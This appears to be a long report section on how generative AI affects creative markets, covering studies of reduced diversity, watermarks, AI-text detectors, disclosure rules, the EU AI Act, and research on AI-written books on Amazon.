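A fairer test gives people and models the same task. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, did this with metaphors by native and non-native English speakers. Some wrote alone, some received ideas from AI, and some thought of their own metaphor and used AI only to help explain it. They then measured how close each metaphor's meaning was to the average of the others on the same topic. A higher score meant the metaphor was more like the others.

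Native speakers scored 0.421 when they wrote alone, 0.426 when AI helped with the explanation and 0.457 when AI supplied the ideas, with higher scores meaning less variety. Non-native speakers were more varied when they wrote alone, at 0.398, but AI ideas raised their score to 0.451, almost the same as native speakers using AI ideas. The loss of variety therefore came mainly from letting AI supply the ideas, although help with the explanations did make the wording more alike.

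Dong and Yakura also had three models write metaphors as each participant, using details such as age, education and first language. Every set of AI metaphors was less varied than every set by people, including people who had used AI ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the most varied metaphors, reached 75.3% of the variety of people writing alone. Raising the models' randomness increased variety only up to a point, and the one setting that went further produced text in which about one word in seven was gibberish.

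### How variety changes as more people use AI

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens as AI use spreads. It uses 800 very short stories and 800 scientific hypotheses, some written by people, some by the model Qwen3 and some by both together. One task was to explain why the stars might be disappearing one by one. In the published examples, people suggested a passing cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy, and an artist erasing an illusion, while all three AI answers involved dark matter.

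They define variety as the average difference between two works picked at random. If a share x of writers use AI, it is

D(x) = (1 − x)²D_H + x²D_A + 2x(1 − x)D_HA

where D_H is the average difference between two works by people alone, D_A is the difference between two works made with AI, and D_HA is the difference between one of each. Suppose these are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8. When half of writers use AI, variety falls only from 0.8 to 0.7, because many pairs still include a work by a person alone. When everyone uses it, variety falls to 0.4. Most of the loss comes late, so a market with few AI users may look safer than it is.

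In the experiment, raters preferred the AI's work on average, and variety generally fell as more people used AI. It fell fastest when people copied the AI's answer. It fell less when people used several models or went back and forth with the AI over ideas.

This measure can fall without readers losing anything, as when a library adds a thousand nearly identical stories, which lowers the average difference between its books, but keeps every book it already had. Readers do lose variety when people who would have written something of their own use the AI's idea instead. Writers have a reason to do that, because independent raters in Dong and Yakura's experiment gave higher scores to metaphors based on AI ideas. Non-native speakers who worked with the AI in their own language were an exception, because they could get better ratings without making the collection less varied.

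Short experiments may also exaggerate the problem. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) followed people through longer writing sessions and found that they gradually moved away from the AI's first suggestions, recovering much but not all of the lost variety.

Most of these experiments also give everyone the same task, while authors and artists usually choose what to make. If people ask for pictures of different things, even a single model will produce a varied collection. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online image marketplace and found that the variety and quality of images on sale rose after AI arrived because many new sellers joined, even though AI images displaced some human-made ones.

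## The view that filtering moves to platforms, reputations and proof of origin

Extra good novels don't help readers who can't find them, so even the argument for abundance depends on some filter still working. A third view is that filters survive cheap production, but filtering passes to the platforms that control rankings, to makers with established names, and to organisations that certify where a work came from. This hurts newcomers most because they have no record for anyone to consult.

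Something like this has already happened on Freelancer.com, where employers relied more on work history after AI made written proposals less useful for judging applicants. The economist Christos Makridis, writing for the Association for Cultural Economics International, found no general collapse in artists' earnings in early data from after late 2022. He expects later gains to depend heavily on how platforms are run and on whether audiences who want human-made work can get credible evidence that a work is human-made.

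A platform with a million titles can show only a few on a screen, so its ranking largely determines what people see. Software can rank any number of works, but it learns from how audiences respond, and a new work has no responses yet. Suppose a platform shows new comics to readers a million times a month to find out what they like, and that 2% of readers save a good comic while 1% save a weak one. With 1,000 new comics a month, each gets 1,000 showings. If the platform promotes every comic with at least 15 saves, it promotes about 90% of the good ones and 8% of the weak ones.

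If 10,000 comics arrive instead, each gets only 100 showings. Promoting those with at least two saves lets through about 60% of the good ones and 26% of the weak ones. The platform could test new comics more often, but readers would then see more weak ones. Favouring makers whose earlier comics did well requires less testing.

### Reputation as a bond

The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained in 1981 why buyers can trust a known seller's name. A seller keeps quality up as long as bad work would lose more in future profit than it saves, so the reputation acts as a bond that the seller forfeits by cheating.

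Suppose a novelist earns $30,000 from one book a year and puts in $20,000 worth of work, for a profit of $10,000. If the novelist discounts future income by 10% a year, all the later profits are worth $100,000 today. A careless AI draft takes only $2,000 worth of work. Selling one under the same name would save $18,000 once, but the readers would then leave, and the novelist would lose later profits worth $100,000.

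But AI makes cheating more tempting. If a careless book used to take $15,000 worth of work, cheating saved $5,000, and a future profit of $500 a year was enough to deter it. Deterring it now takes a future profit of $1,800 a year, which many minor authors don't earn. The threat of losing that profit also works only if readers can tell careless books from careful ones.

A writer's good reputation becomes more valuable to readers as weak books become more common. If half the books by unknown writers are worth reading, a reader has to start two, on average, to find a good one. If more weak books cut that share to one in ten, the reader has to start ten. A trusted writer whose books are worth reading nine times in ten saves the reader about one false start in the first case and about nine in the second.

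Unknown writers cannot post this bond because they have no future sales to lose. Carl Shapiro showed in 1983 that such sellers have to build a reputation by selling good work at the price of mediocre work until buyers learn the difference. That takes longer when fewer readers will try an unknown writer. Pen names make the problem worse because anyone who sells bad work can start again under a new one. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that when people can easily take on new identities, others have reason to distrust all newcomers, including honest ones.

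Newcomers with no reputation of their own can still rely on someone else's. A publisher risks its own reputation when it signs an unknown novelist, so traditional gatekeepers may find new work as guarantors. But a track record is only as useful as the information in it, and the ratings on Freelancer.com were a weak guide to ability.

### Superstars

Sherwin Rosen's 1981 article "The Economics of Superstars" explains how small differences in talent can produce huge differences in income. This happens when lesser work is a poor substitute for better work, and when serving a large audience takes little more effort than serving a small one. If two comedians, one slightly funnier than the other, each fill a 500-seat club, they earn the same. If each instead offers a recording to the same 1,000 people, who will each buy only one, nearly everyone picks the funnier comedian's.

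Cheap copying created this effect long before AI. AI could strengthen it by driving cautious audiences towards names they know, and by letting a star release more work than one person has time to make. But Moshe Adler argued in 1985 that stars can emerge even among equally talented artists, because people enjoy an artist more when they can talk about the work with others who know it. A market that relies on famous names may therefore filter for merit less well than it appears to.

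### Signed metadata

Provenance is evidence of who or what made a work and how. For images and other files, the main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Software that creates or edits a file writes a record of what it did and computes a fingerprint, a short code derived from the file's contents. It then signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and compute the fingerprint again. If someone has altered the file since it was signed, the fingerprints won't match.

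A successful check proves that a particular company's software or device signed that record for that exact file. Camera makers use the standard too, so a photographer can offer evidence that a picture came from a camera. This evidence doesn't show that the scene was real, because someone could photograph an AI image on a screen.

Proof of origin usually fails because the record is lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, resizing, screenshots and changes of file format among the causes. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, rates signed metadata as fully reliable in the sense that others cannot forge it, but notes that it is easy to remove and needs a richer format than plain text. False matches should therefore be very rare, but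 the rate of missed files depends on how people share them, so no laboratory test can establish it.

### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the work, so it can survive copying. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the method for text. A language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one at random. With a watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

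In a simplified version, the key always picks one of two equally good words. Over 100 such choices, unmarked text will match the key's choice about 50 times by luck, and marked text will match it all 100 times. A detector that reports a watermark at 62 or more matches will wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts.

Changing a word can also break the matches for the words after it, because the key for each word uses the words before it. Suppose the key uses the previous four words and an editor changes a quarter of the words at random. The chance that a word and its four predecessors all survive is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. In a 100-word text, about 24 words are then certain to match and about 38 of the rest match by chance. With about 62 matches in all, the detector misses the text roughly half the time.

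OpenAI's tests show a steeper drop in detection. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that a detector set to a 1% false-positive rate caught about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words each) and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematical passages because they allow less choice of words. Detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed.

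A watermark also gives limited information about authorship. Anthropic warns that it cannot distinguish text that its model Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the worry that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts could mark them as AI work. This is unlikely with light proofreading, which leaves nearly all the person's words in place, but the worry is correct for translation, because Claude chooses every word. If Claude translated a novel that a person wrote entirely in Portuguese, the English edition could test positive.

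Puccetti also identifies a trade-off between making a watermark hard to remove and making it hard to forge. If a watermark survives editing, someone can insert harmful claims into a marked text and make it look as if the AI company's model wrote them. A watermark that nobody can forge is usually easy to remove. Someone who wants to publish junk without a watermark can also use a model that anyone can download and modify.

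Ordinary readers mostly can't check whether a text is AI-generated. OpenAI is giving its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic offers access to its own detector to certain groups, such as regulators, news media and educational organisations, and to some businesses.

### Statistical detectors

Detection software such as Pangram doesn't need a key. It estimates from the phrasing and other patterns whether a text resembles AI writing, so it can catch text from many models, including those without watermarks. But a person may write in a similar way, so the resemblance doesn't prove that AI wrote the text.

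AI-text detectors vary widely in accuracy. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one. Pangram's false positive and false negative rates were both close to zero, and it was the only detector that could keep false positives below 0.5% without missing much more AI text. The open-source detector did far worse. Newer AI models and better tools for disguising AI text could change these results.

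Even a small error rate matters to a publisher with many submissions. If 10,000 people submit manuscripts they wrote themselves, the publisher accuses 100 of them at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 50 at a rate of 0.5%.

The reliability of a detector's flag depends on what share of the manuscripts are written by AI. Suppose those 10,000 human manuscripts arrive alongside 1,000 written by AI, and the detector catches 95% of the AI ones with a false-positive rate of 1%. It will flag 950 AI manuscripts and 100 human ones, so about one flag in ten will be false. If only 100 AI manuscripts arrive, it will flag 95 of them and the same 100 human ones, so just over half of the flags will be false. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask an author for drafts or notes, but poor grounds for a ban.

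### Certificates

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched its Human Authored mark in January 2025. An author registers a book, declares that a person wrote the text, and signs a licence to display the mark. The rules allow minor help, such as spell-checking. The mark proves that a named author made this declaration. The Guild relies mainly on the author's word, and the share of false declarations is unknown.

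By Spence's reasoning, a certificate separates honest authors from liars only if liars expect to lose more by using it. The paperwork is the same for both, so the difference must come from the risk of exposure. Suppose the certificate adds $2,000 to a book's earnings and a liar has a 2% chance of exposure. An author whose career is worth $200,000 would expect to lose $4,000 by lying, which is more than the certificate adds, while someone with a new pen name worth $10,000 would expect to lose only $200. The certificate is thus most believable from authors who already have a reputation, and it helps newcomers less than they might hope.

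### The incentive to disclose

Many platforms ask makers to declare their use of AI. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model how makers respond. Each can work without AI, use AI and declare it, or use AI and hide it. Viewers value work labelled as AI at only a fraction f of its quality. The fraction varies between subjects, and it might be high for a background pattern and low for a memoir. The payoffs are

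without AI: 1 − r − c

declaring AI: (1 − r)fv − δc

hiding AI: (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

where human work has a quality of 1, v is the quality of AI work, r is the platform's share of revenue, c is the cost of working by hand, and δ is the fraction of that cost that remains with AI. The platform detects hidden AI work with probability β. Viewers then discount it by a further factor k for the deception, and the platform imposes a penalty p.

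Wu and colleagues illustrate the model with r = 0.3, c = 0.5, β = 0.6 and k = 0.8. If AI work is also as good as human work (v = 1) and halves the cost (δ = 0.5), then without a penalty for hiding AI use, makers declare it only when viewers keep more than 77% of their regard for work labelled as AI. Between 51% and 77%, makers use AI and hide it, and below 51% they work by hand. A penalty worth 11% of the value of a human work is enough to stop all makers from hiding AI use.

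With that penalty, the platform earns about 5% more than if it ran its detector without asking for declarations, but makers as a group earn about 11% less. Wu and colleagues find that makers lose whenever the platform chooses to require disclosure. The rule discourages people from using AI, so average quality rises if AI work is worse than human work and falls if it is better.

Better detectors would reduce the incentive to hide AI use. Wu and colleagues cite detection accuracy below 80%, but their evidence is from 2023. In the example above, if the detector were right 80% of the time, nobody would gain by hiding AI use, even without a penalty. Hiding it would become worthwhile again if AI work became about 16% better than human work, because the discount it avoids would then apply to more valuable work.

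The platform's incentives are less reassuring, because in the model accurate detection reduces its revenue once AI work is good enough. Detection attaches off-putting labels to work that viewers would have liked. The platform's best penalty eventually falls to zero. The model also assumes that a wrongly accused maker can always win an appeal at no cost, so it leaves out one of the main dangers to honest authors.

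AI companies face a similar conflict. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* (2024) relays a report that OpenAI had a text watermark ready for about a year but was divided over releasing it. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. OpenAI changed course only after European law required marking.

### What the law requires

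The European Union's AI Act now has the West's broadest requirement to mark AI-generated content. Article 50 requires companies that provide generative AI systems to make the systems' text, images, audio and video detectable by machines as AI-generated, as far as this is technically feasible. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026), with a grace period until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

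The Act exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, although Puccetti points out that it never defines assistance. The EU's voluntary code of practice also exempts passages under 200 tokens from its marking scheme. Some critics say steering word choice must make writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

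People who publish AI work have a narrower duty to tell the audience. They must disclose deepfakes, meaning images, audio or video that falsely appear to show real people, places or events. Barnes & Thornburg explains that for text, the duty generally covers only published material that informs the public on matters of public interest. It doesn't apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. An AI-written romance novel would therefore normally need a hidden mark from the AI company but no notice on the cover.

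How widely the marks are used outside Europe depends on company policy. Anthropic is marking text from supported models worldwide. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it would mark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU and leave marking optional for business customers elsewhere who build on its models.

Other governments' rules differ from the EU's. California's new transparency rules, which took effect in the same week as the EU's, require large AI providers to mark images, video and audio but not text. China has required both visible labels and hidden marks since September 2025, and it also requires platforms to check for them.

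### Objections and replies

A work's origin is an imperfect guide to its quality. Suppose a shop can choose from 1,000 human novels, 10% of them good, and 4,000 AI novels, 2% of them good. Stocking only the human novels raises the share of good ones from 3.6% to 10%, but excludes 80 good AI novels. If AI novels became as good as human ones on average, knowing that a novel was written by a human would not help readers judge its quality.

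Some readers care about a work's origin for its own sake, as people care whether a painting is a forgery. A label helps these readers even if it doesn't indicate quality. This is a good reason to tell readers the truth about where a work came from, but a weaker one for hiding AI work from people who don't mind it.

Labels can also penalise honest makers, because audiences value work less when its maker admits to using AI, while a maker who hides it may escape that penalty. Automatic watermarks partly solve this problem because they don't leave disclosure up to the maker. But they catch people who paste AI text unchanged more often than people who rewrite it to avoid detection, so the penalty still falls more heavily on people who aren't trying to hide their use of AI.

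The objection about platforms' power is harder to answer. A platform can rank a work so low that few people see it, and the maker may never learn why. Platforms that use AI detectors also decide how many false accusations to tolerate. Defenders reply that platforms want satisfied customers and that dissatisfied ones can leave. But customers won't leave over a book they don't know exists, and an author whose readers are all on one platform risks losing them by leaving.

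Checks that outsiders can run would help more. Anyone with suitable software can check a C2PA signature. For text, Puccetti proposes a public service, run by a trusted authority or several independent ones, that would send a passage to each participating company's detector. Authors and small publishers could then check a claim themselves, but AI companies would have to agree to take part. The service also wouldn't change how platforms rank the work afterwards.

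### Where the three views part

The arguments for collapse, for abundance and for a transfer of filtering depend on different answers to six questions.

- Does AI work displace work that people value? The case for abundance is strong if AI books and songs mostly add to what people would have made anyway, and weak if human makers earn too little to continue.
- Can makers game the rankings? If fake listeners and bought reviews can push junk upwards, platforms will not be able to do the filtering that the third view assigns to them.
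- Can human gatekeepers keep up? Collapse becomes likely where submissions grow faster than editors and referees can read them, unless screening tools or limits on submissions make up the difference.
- Can people still judge the work? More attempts produce more successes only if somebody can recognise a success, and reputations protect quality only if audiences notice when it drops.
- Do automated measures still track quality? Ratings, clicks and AI judges could handle almost any volume, but they may end up rewarding whatever AI systems are best at imitating.
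- Does the flood spoil the data that AI models learn from? If it does, later models could produce worse or more uniform work, and the extra supply on which the case for abundance relies would lose much of its value.

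## Books: does a flood of titles crowd out good ones or add to them?

Books are one of the easier places to study whether AI work displaces work that people value, because researchers can count the new titles on Amazon and see how many readers rated each one. Authors had also been self-publishing without gatekeepers for 15 years before ChatGPT, so there is a record of how well ratings and rankings worked when publishing cost little but writing a book still took a lot of work.

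### Self-publishing before AI

Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's self-publishing service, lets people list an e-book for free. To choose among books, buyers use star ratings, written reviews and sales ranks, which give recent sales the most weight. "Storming the gatekeepers" (Waldfogel and Reimers, 2015) showed that self-published works had become a significant part of the market within a few years of the Kindle's release. Many self-published books became bestsellers, as the "nobody knows" principle would predict.

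Publishers soon used sales of self-published e-books as a free test of demand. Amanda Hocking, whose novels publishers had repeatedly rejected, sold more than a million e-books before St. Martin's Press paid her about $2 million in 2011 for a new series. In 2022, Christian Peukert and Imke Reimers reported that, across about 50,000 publishing deals, the price a publisher paid for a book came to match its later success more closely as digital publishing supplied more information about demand.

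The new filters were also open to abuse, especially after Amazon launched Kindle Unlimited in 2014. Subscribers now pay about $12 a month for unlimited access to a catalogue that has grown from 600,000 titles to more than 5 million, according to the January 2026 version of Reimers and Waldfogel's paper. At first, Amazon paid authors a flat amount once a borrower had read a tenth of a book, so a pamphlet earned as much as a long novel. In 2015 it began paying for each page read.

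Some authors then padded new books with several old ones and put a link at the front that took readers straight to the end. Amazon's system counted all the pages in between as read. At roughly the usual rate of half a cent a page, a 300-page novel earned $1.50 and a 3,000-page bundle earned $15. Amazon eventually capped payment at 3,000 pages per reader for each title.

### Three times as many books

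To measure what AI changed, Reimers and Waldfogel counted the English-language e-books that Amazon listed in each of 30 categories from 2020 to 2025. They found about 10 million in all and drew a random sample of 331,360. New releases rose from about 100,000 a month to over 300,000. In travel, the busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many releases as the busiest month of 2022.

According to FlowingData, Amazon said its internal figures did not show that much growth but would not share them. ISBN registrations are a poor check on the growth because many self-published e-books don't have an ISBN. Registrations fell between 2023 and 2024, but those for self-published titles rose by 39% in 2025.

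Reimers and Waldfogel measure a book's usage by its number of ratings. Because older books have had longer to collect ratings, the researchers recorded the counts in February and April 2026 and used the growth at each age to project how many ratings every book would have six years after release. In earlier data, the correlation between ratings and estimated sales was nearly 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after about seven months, so the measure is useful for averages over thousands of books but unreliable for any one recent title.

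They also ran the detector Pangram on 1,000-word previews of more than 50,000 books. Pangram flagged almost no text as AI-written in books from 2020 to 2022, which suggests that false positives were rare, at least for writing from that period. The share of books with some AI text then rose to 30% during 2023 and passed 60% during 2025.

Books with AI text had about 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month, with ratings projected to six years. Their star ratings were also about 0.2 lower. The raw averages, 6 ratings for AI books and 83 for the others, overstate the gap because the AI books were newer. Average usage fell after 2022 because AI books made up more of the total, while the number and usage of books without detected AI stayed roughly constant.

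The gap narrowed over time. In eight smaller subject areas where the researchers could follow authors' careers, AI books received about 11% as many ratings as other books in 2023 and 22% in 2025. Most of the gap reflected which authors used AI. More than 40% of the books by authors who started after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by returning authors. The returning authors who used AI tended to have been less successful before.

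When the same author published both AI and non-AI books, the AI books received about 35% fewer ratings in 2023 and 29% fewer in 2025. Even this comparison may not isolate the effect of AI, since authors might use it mainly for the projects they care least about.

### How much readers gained

In the May 2026 revision of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus from new books by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. Consumer surplus is what books are worth to readers beyond what they pay. For each year, they compared the value of all new books with the value of only those without detected AI text.

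Their formula can be simplified, as an approximation, to

gain ≈ (1 ÷ (1 − a))^(1 − σ) − 1

where a is AI books' share of all usage of that year's new books, and σ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how readily readers substitute one book for another. With their main value for σ, 0.443, a gain of 7% implies that a is about 12%. AI books were therefore over half of the new titles in 2025 but received only about an eighth of the usage. If σ is higher, the gain is smaller, because readers would have been nearly as happy with a different book.

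This calculation counts every AI book as an addition. The true gain may be lower, because some authors might have written the same book by hand, and AI competition may have kept some human books from being written. The calculation could instead understate the gain if the detector missed some AI books, because their value would then be counted as the value of human books.

The January version of the paper projected a much larger gain, but for a different scenario. It estimated how readers would fare in the long run if all books came from the process that produced the 2023–2025 releases instead of the one that produced the 2020–2022 releases. With the same number of books, readers would lose 13%, because the average book was worse. With twice as many books, they would gain 24%, and with three times as many, 53%.

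That version had no AI detection, so it drew its extra books from everything released in 2023–2025, including work by people. In the May figures, about 60% of those books had no detected AI text. At that rate, the tripled set of 10.8 million would contain about 6.5 million human books, compared with 3.6 million books released in total in 2020–2022. Much of the projected gain came from human books that AI did not bring about, so the May estimate is a better guide to what AI added.

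The estimates also depend on the details of the method. NBER's summary describes the same kind of comparison as January's but puts the gain at roughly 5% with the actual number of releases and 10% if output tripled. Another version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), describes the gain only as modest.

The blog Conversable Economist accepts the modest gain, provided readers can easily ignore the worst books. Its author, who reads many mysteries, adds that help from AI could probably have improved some of the middling ones.

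### Dilution in genre fiction

Authors could lose even if readers gain. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty and colleagues examined 14,419 self-published genre fiction e-books, such as romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They left out books that had barely sold and got daily sales figures for the rest from one of the five largest publishers.

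They ran Pangram on the full text of every book and sorted the books by the share of passages it flagged as AI-generated. They counted a book as having substantial AI text if that share was above 25%.

| AI text in the book | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light (up to 25%) | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial (over 25%) | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

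These figures cover any advance orders for each book plus roughly its first 90 days on sale. Books with substantial AI text made up a smaller share of sales than of titles, but their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026.

AI books also reached the top ranks. Chakrabarty and colleagues listed the 25 best-ranked books in each genre and quarter, and by the end of the period 31% of the new entries had substantial AI text. The lists include only books in the sample, so a place on one is easier to get than a place in Amazon's own top 25. Because each list has only 25 places, an AI book that enters it displaces another book, even if that book loses no sales.

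The paper's best-known result is that 19.2 times as many books were selling in early 2026 as in the first quarter of 2023, but their quarterly revenue was only 8.9 times as high. In that first quarter, the sample contained only books released in the previous three months. By 2026 it contained more than three years of releases, so the number of books selling and their revenue would both have risen steeply even if the rate of new releases had stayed constant.

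The gap between the two numbers is also weak evidence of dilution, because it can appear even when no book takes sales from another. If authors release 100 books every quarter, and each book earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every later one, the thirteenth quarter will have 13 times as many books selling as the first but only 3.4 times the revenue, because most of the books are old.

Comparing launch periods avoids this problem because the books are the same age. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, average revenue per book that sold at least one copy fell in six of the eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of the eight, so low-earning AI books don't fully explain the decline. This is much better evidence of dilution, although revenue per book rose in 2024, when AI books were already spreading.

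The exception was the combined fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror group, where revenue per book rose by 35% among books with no AI text. AI text appeared in this group last and in the smallest amounts, and Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as a sign that a general slump did not cause the losses elsewhere. But this is only one group, and a change in readers' tastes could also explain the rise.

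Kindle Unlimited may make dilution worse. Books with no AI text had a larger share of sales than books with substantial AI text, but the gap was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more books were available through the service. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author, which could explain the difference, but the genres differ in other ways too.

### Whether the two studies conflict

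Reimers and Waldfogel found that usage of human-written books held steady, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found that books with no AI text were earning less. Both findings could be right, because the two teams studied different books and measured success differently. Even for the same books, earnings could fall while usage held steady if prices dropped.

Reimers and Waldfogel's sample covers every subject and includes books from traditional publishers. In this sample, AI spread fastest in nonfiction, such as travel and computing, and was less common than average in romance and general fiction. Self-published novelists could therefore lose a lot of income without much effect on the average for all human-written books.

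The two teams also averaged differently. Chakrabarty and colleagues divided total revenue by the number of books, so a few bestsellers have a large influence. Reimers and Waldfogel averaged the logarithm of each book's ratings, which mostly reflects the typical book. If five novels earn $20,000 each and 95 earn $200 each, halving the top five's sales cuts revenue per book by 42%, from $1,190 to $690. But it lowers the average logarithm only as much as a drop of about 3% in every book's revenue would.

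The teams also observed the books for different lengths of time. Reimers and Waldfogel last counted ratings for December 2025 books about four months after release, and they projected later ratings from how older books were gaining them. If newer books are losing readers' attention sooner than older ones did, the projection overstates their success.

The teams also defined a human book slightly differently. A novel with a human opening and AI text in later chapters would count as human if judged by a preview, but not if judged by the full text. If successful authors began using a little AI, their books would no longer belong to the group that Chakrabarty and colleagues classed as having no AI text. Revenue per book in that group could then fall even if no author's income did.

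These differences are large enough to explain the conflict, but nobody has shown that they do. Showing this would require data on both ratings and revenue for the same human-written novels over the same period. On present evidence, AI has added some books people want to read and has probably reduced what many self-published novelists earn per book.

In Reimers and Waldfogel's data, authors who were active before ChatGPT have been releasing more books, but the number they release without AI text has held steady. The increase therefore seems to come from books made with AI. Steady output of books without AI text does not rule out harm to authors, because many will keep writing for a while after their income falls. Holloway, in *News Summary*, describes the novelist Jess Michaels, who has reported a steep fall in sales as ChatGPT improved.

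Neither study can show what would have happened without AI. Both teams compared periods, genres or authors that differ in other respects, and Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as associations. Prices, readers' tastes and competition from other human authors also changed in these years.

Both studies also depend on Pangram, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* warns that the accuracy of detectors varies sharply with how the text was produced. Pangram's published false-positive rate is 0.04%. Errors at that rate matter little for the group with substantial AI text, because a human novel would be put there only if over a quarter of its passages were wrongly flagged. The distinction between no AI text and light AI text is much less reliable, because it depends on a single flagged passage. If the published rate applied separately to each of 200 passages, about 8% of entirely human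 novels would be counted as having light AI text.

### Market dilution in court

The theory of market dilution has also become important in American copyright law. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors sued Meta for copying their books to train AI models. Meta's defence was fair use, which allows some copying without permission. When judging fair use, a court must consider, among other things, whether the copying harms the market for the original work.

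That harm usually comes from a substitute that reproduces the original. Under the dilution theory, it can also come from large numbers of competing books that copy no passage from the original, if a company copied the original to build the system that wrote them. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025 because the authors had offered no real evidence of such harm, but he said the theory could decide other cases. Judge William Alsup had rejected a similar argument that same week in a case against Anthropic, comparing it to a complaint that schools create more competing authors by teaching children to write well.

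Chakrabarty and colleagues, including the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, address the questions that Chhabria said needed evidence: whether AI and human books compete in the same market, and how that affects sales. Their evidence on falling revenue is relevant, but a court would also want to know how much of the loss came from copying the books in dispute, because competition from AI is not in itself infringement. The researchers add that readers may benefit from more variety and lower prices, so the overall effect on welfare is unclear.

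They also looked for borrowed language by counting phrases of five or more words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge collection of web text. Such phrases covered 45% of the words in the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text, compared with 38% in the top 50 with no AI text and 19% in 200 books that had won or been nominated for literary prizes.

The gap between popular and prize-listed fiction is much larger than the gap between AI and human bestsellers. Genre novels reuse stock descriptions whether a person or an AI writes them, and the measure cannot show that an AI system copied any particular book.

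### High-volume authors and Amazon's rules

The romance novelist Coral Hart used AI to publish 200 novels under 21 pen names in a single year. They sold about 50,000 copies in total, or 250 each on average. According to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), by November 2026 she had written 370 novels with AI since the start of 2025 and was advising other authors not to disclose their use of it. In Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), she says Amazon's algorithm favours authors who release a book at least once a month. Some authors she knows hire more than a dozen ghostwriters.

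Krass reports in *AI-Assisted Writing* that some of Bill Johns's 445 books on Amazon have never sold a copy. The biggest earner in Chakrabarty and colleagues' data brought in $1.7 million in a year, before Amazon's commission, from eight titles with substantial AI text published under one name. The top single book sold 80,431 copies. Some AI-assisted novels evidently find a large audience, and a high release rate is not the only way to reach one.

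Since September 2023, Amazon has required authors to tell it about AI-generated text, images or translations. Publishers Weekly's *Amazon Issues New AI Guidelines for Its KDP Platform* explains that the rule applies even if the author heavily edited the AI's work. Authors don't have to report AI assistance, such as help editing text they wrote themselves. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compares the current rule with archived copies and finds the wording unchanged.

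Amazon does not show these declarations to buyers, so buyers can't use them to choose a book. None of the 14,419 novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample came with a notice telling readers whether it contained AI text.

Amazon's limits on uploads have become stricter. In September 2023, it allowed three new titles a day but said it had not seen a spike in publishing, according to Publishers Weekly's *KDP Will Limit Daily Number of New Titles*. Johns later had a limit of ten a week. Holloway (2026) reports in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* that the limit is now two a week in each format, such as e-book or paperback.

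The new limit of two e-books a week still allows 104 a year. It would have stopped Hart from publishing 200 in a year, and it cuts Johns's maximum by four-fifths. But less prolific authors also contributed to the increase in output. Of the 385 authors in Chakrabarty and colleagues' data who kept releasing books with substantial AI text after their first, 287 published more per month than before, and even the most prolific typically released dozens of books a year. Most of them could keep up their pace under the limit.

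## Streaming music: can ranking and payment rules hold back a flood?

Amazon limits how many books an author can upload, but music services mostly filter songs after upload, through rankings that affect who hears a song and payment rules that affect whether it earns anything. Both depend on play counts, which people can fake, so music is a good test of whether creators can game platforms' filters.

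### From radio to playlists

In the 1990s, an American musician usually needed a record label to pay for a recording, radio stations to play it and shops to stock it. According to *Platforms, Power, and Promotion* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2020), many independent programme directors chose the songs for radio and many store managers chose the records, so a song that one of them turned down had other chances. Walmart's growth to 20% of record sales was enough to worry the industry.

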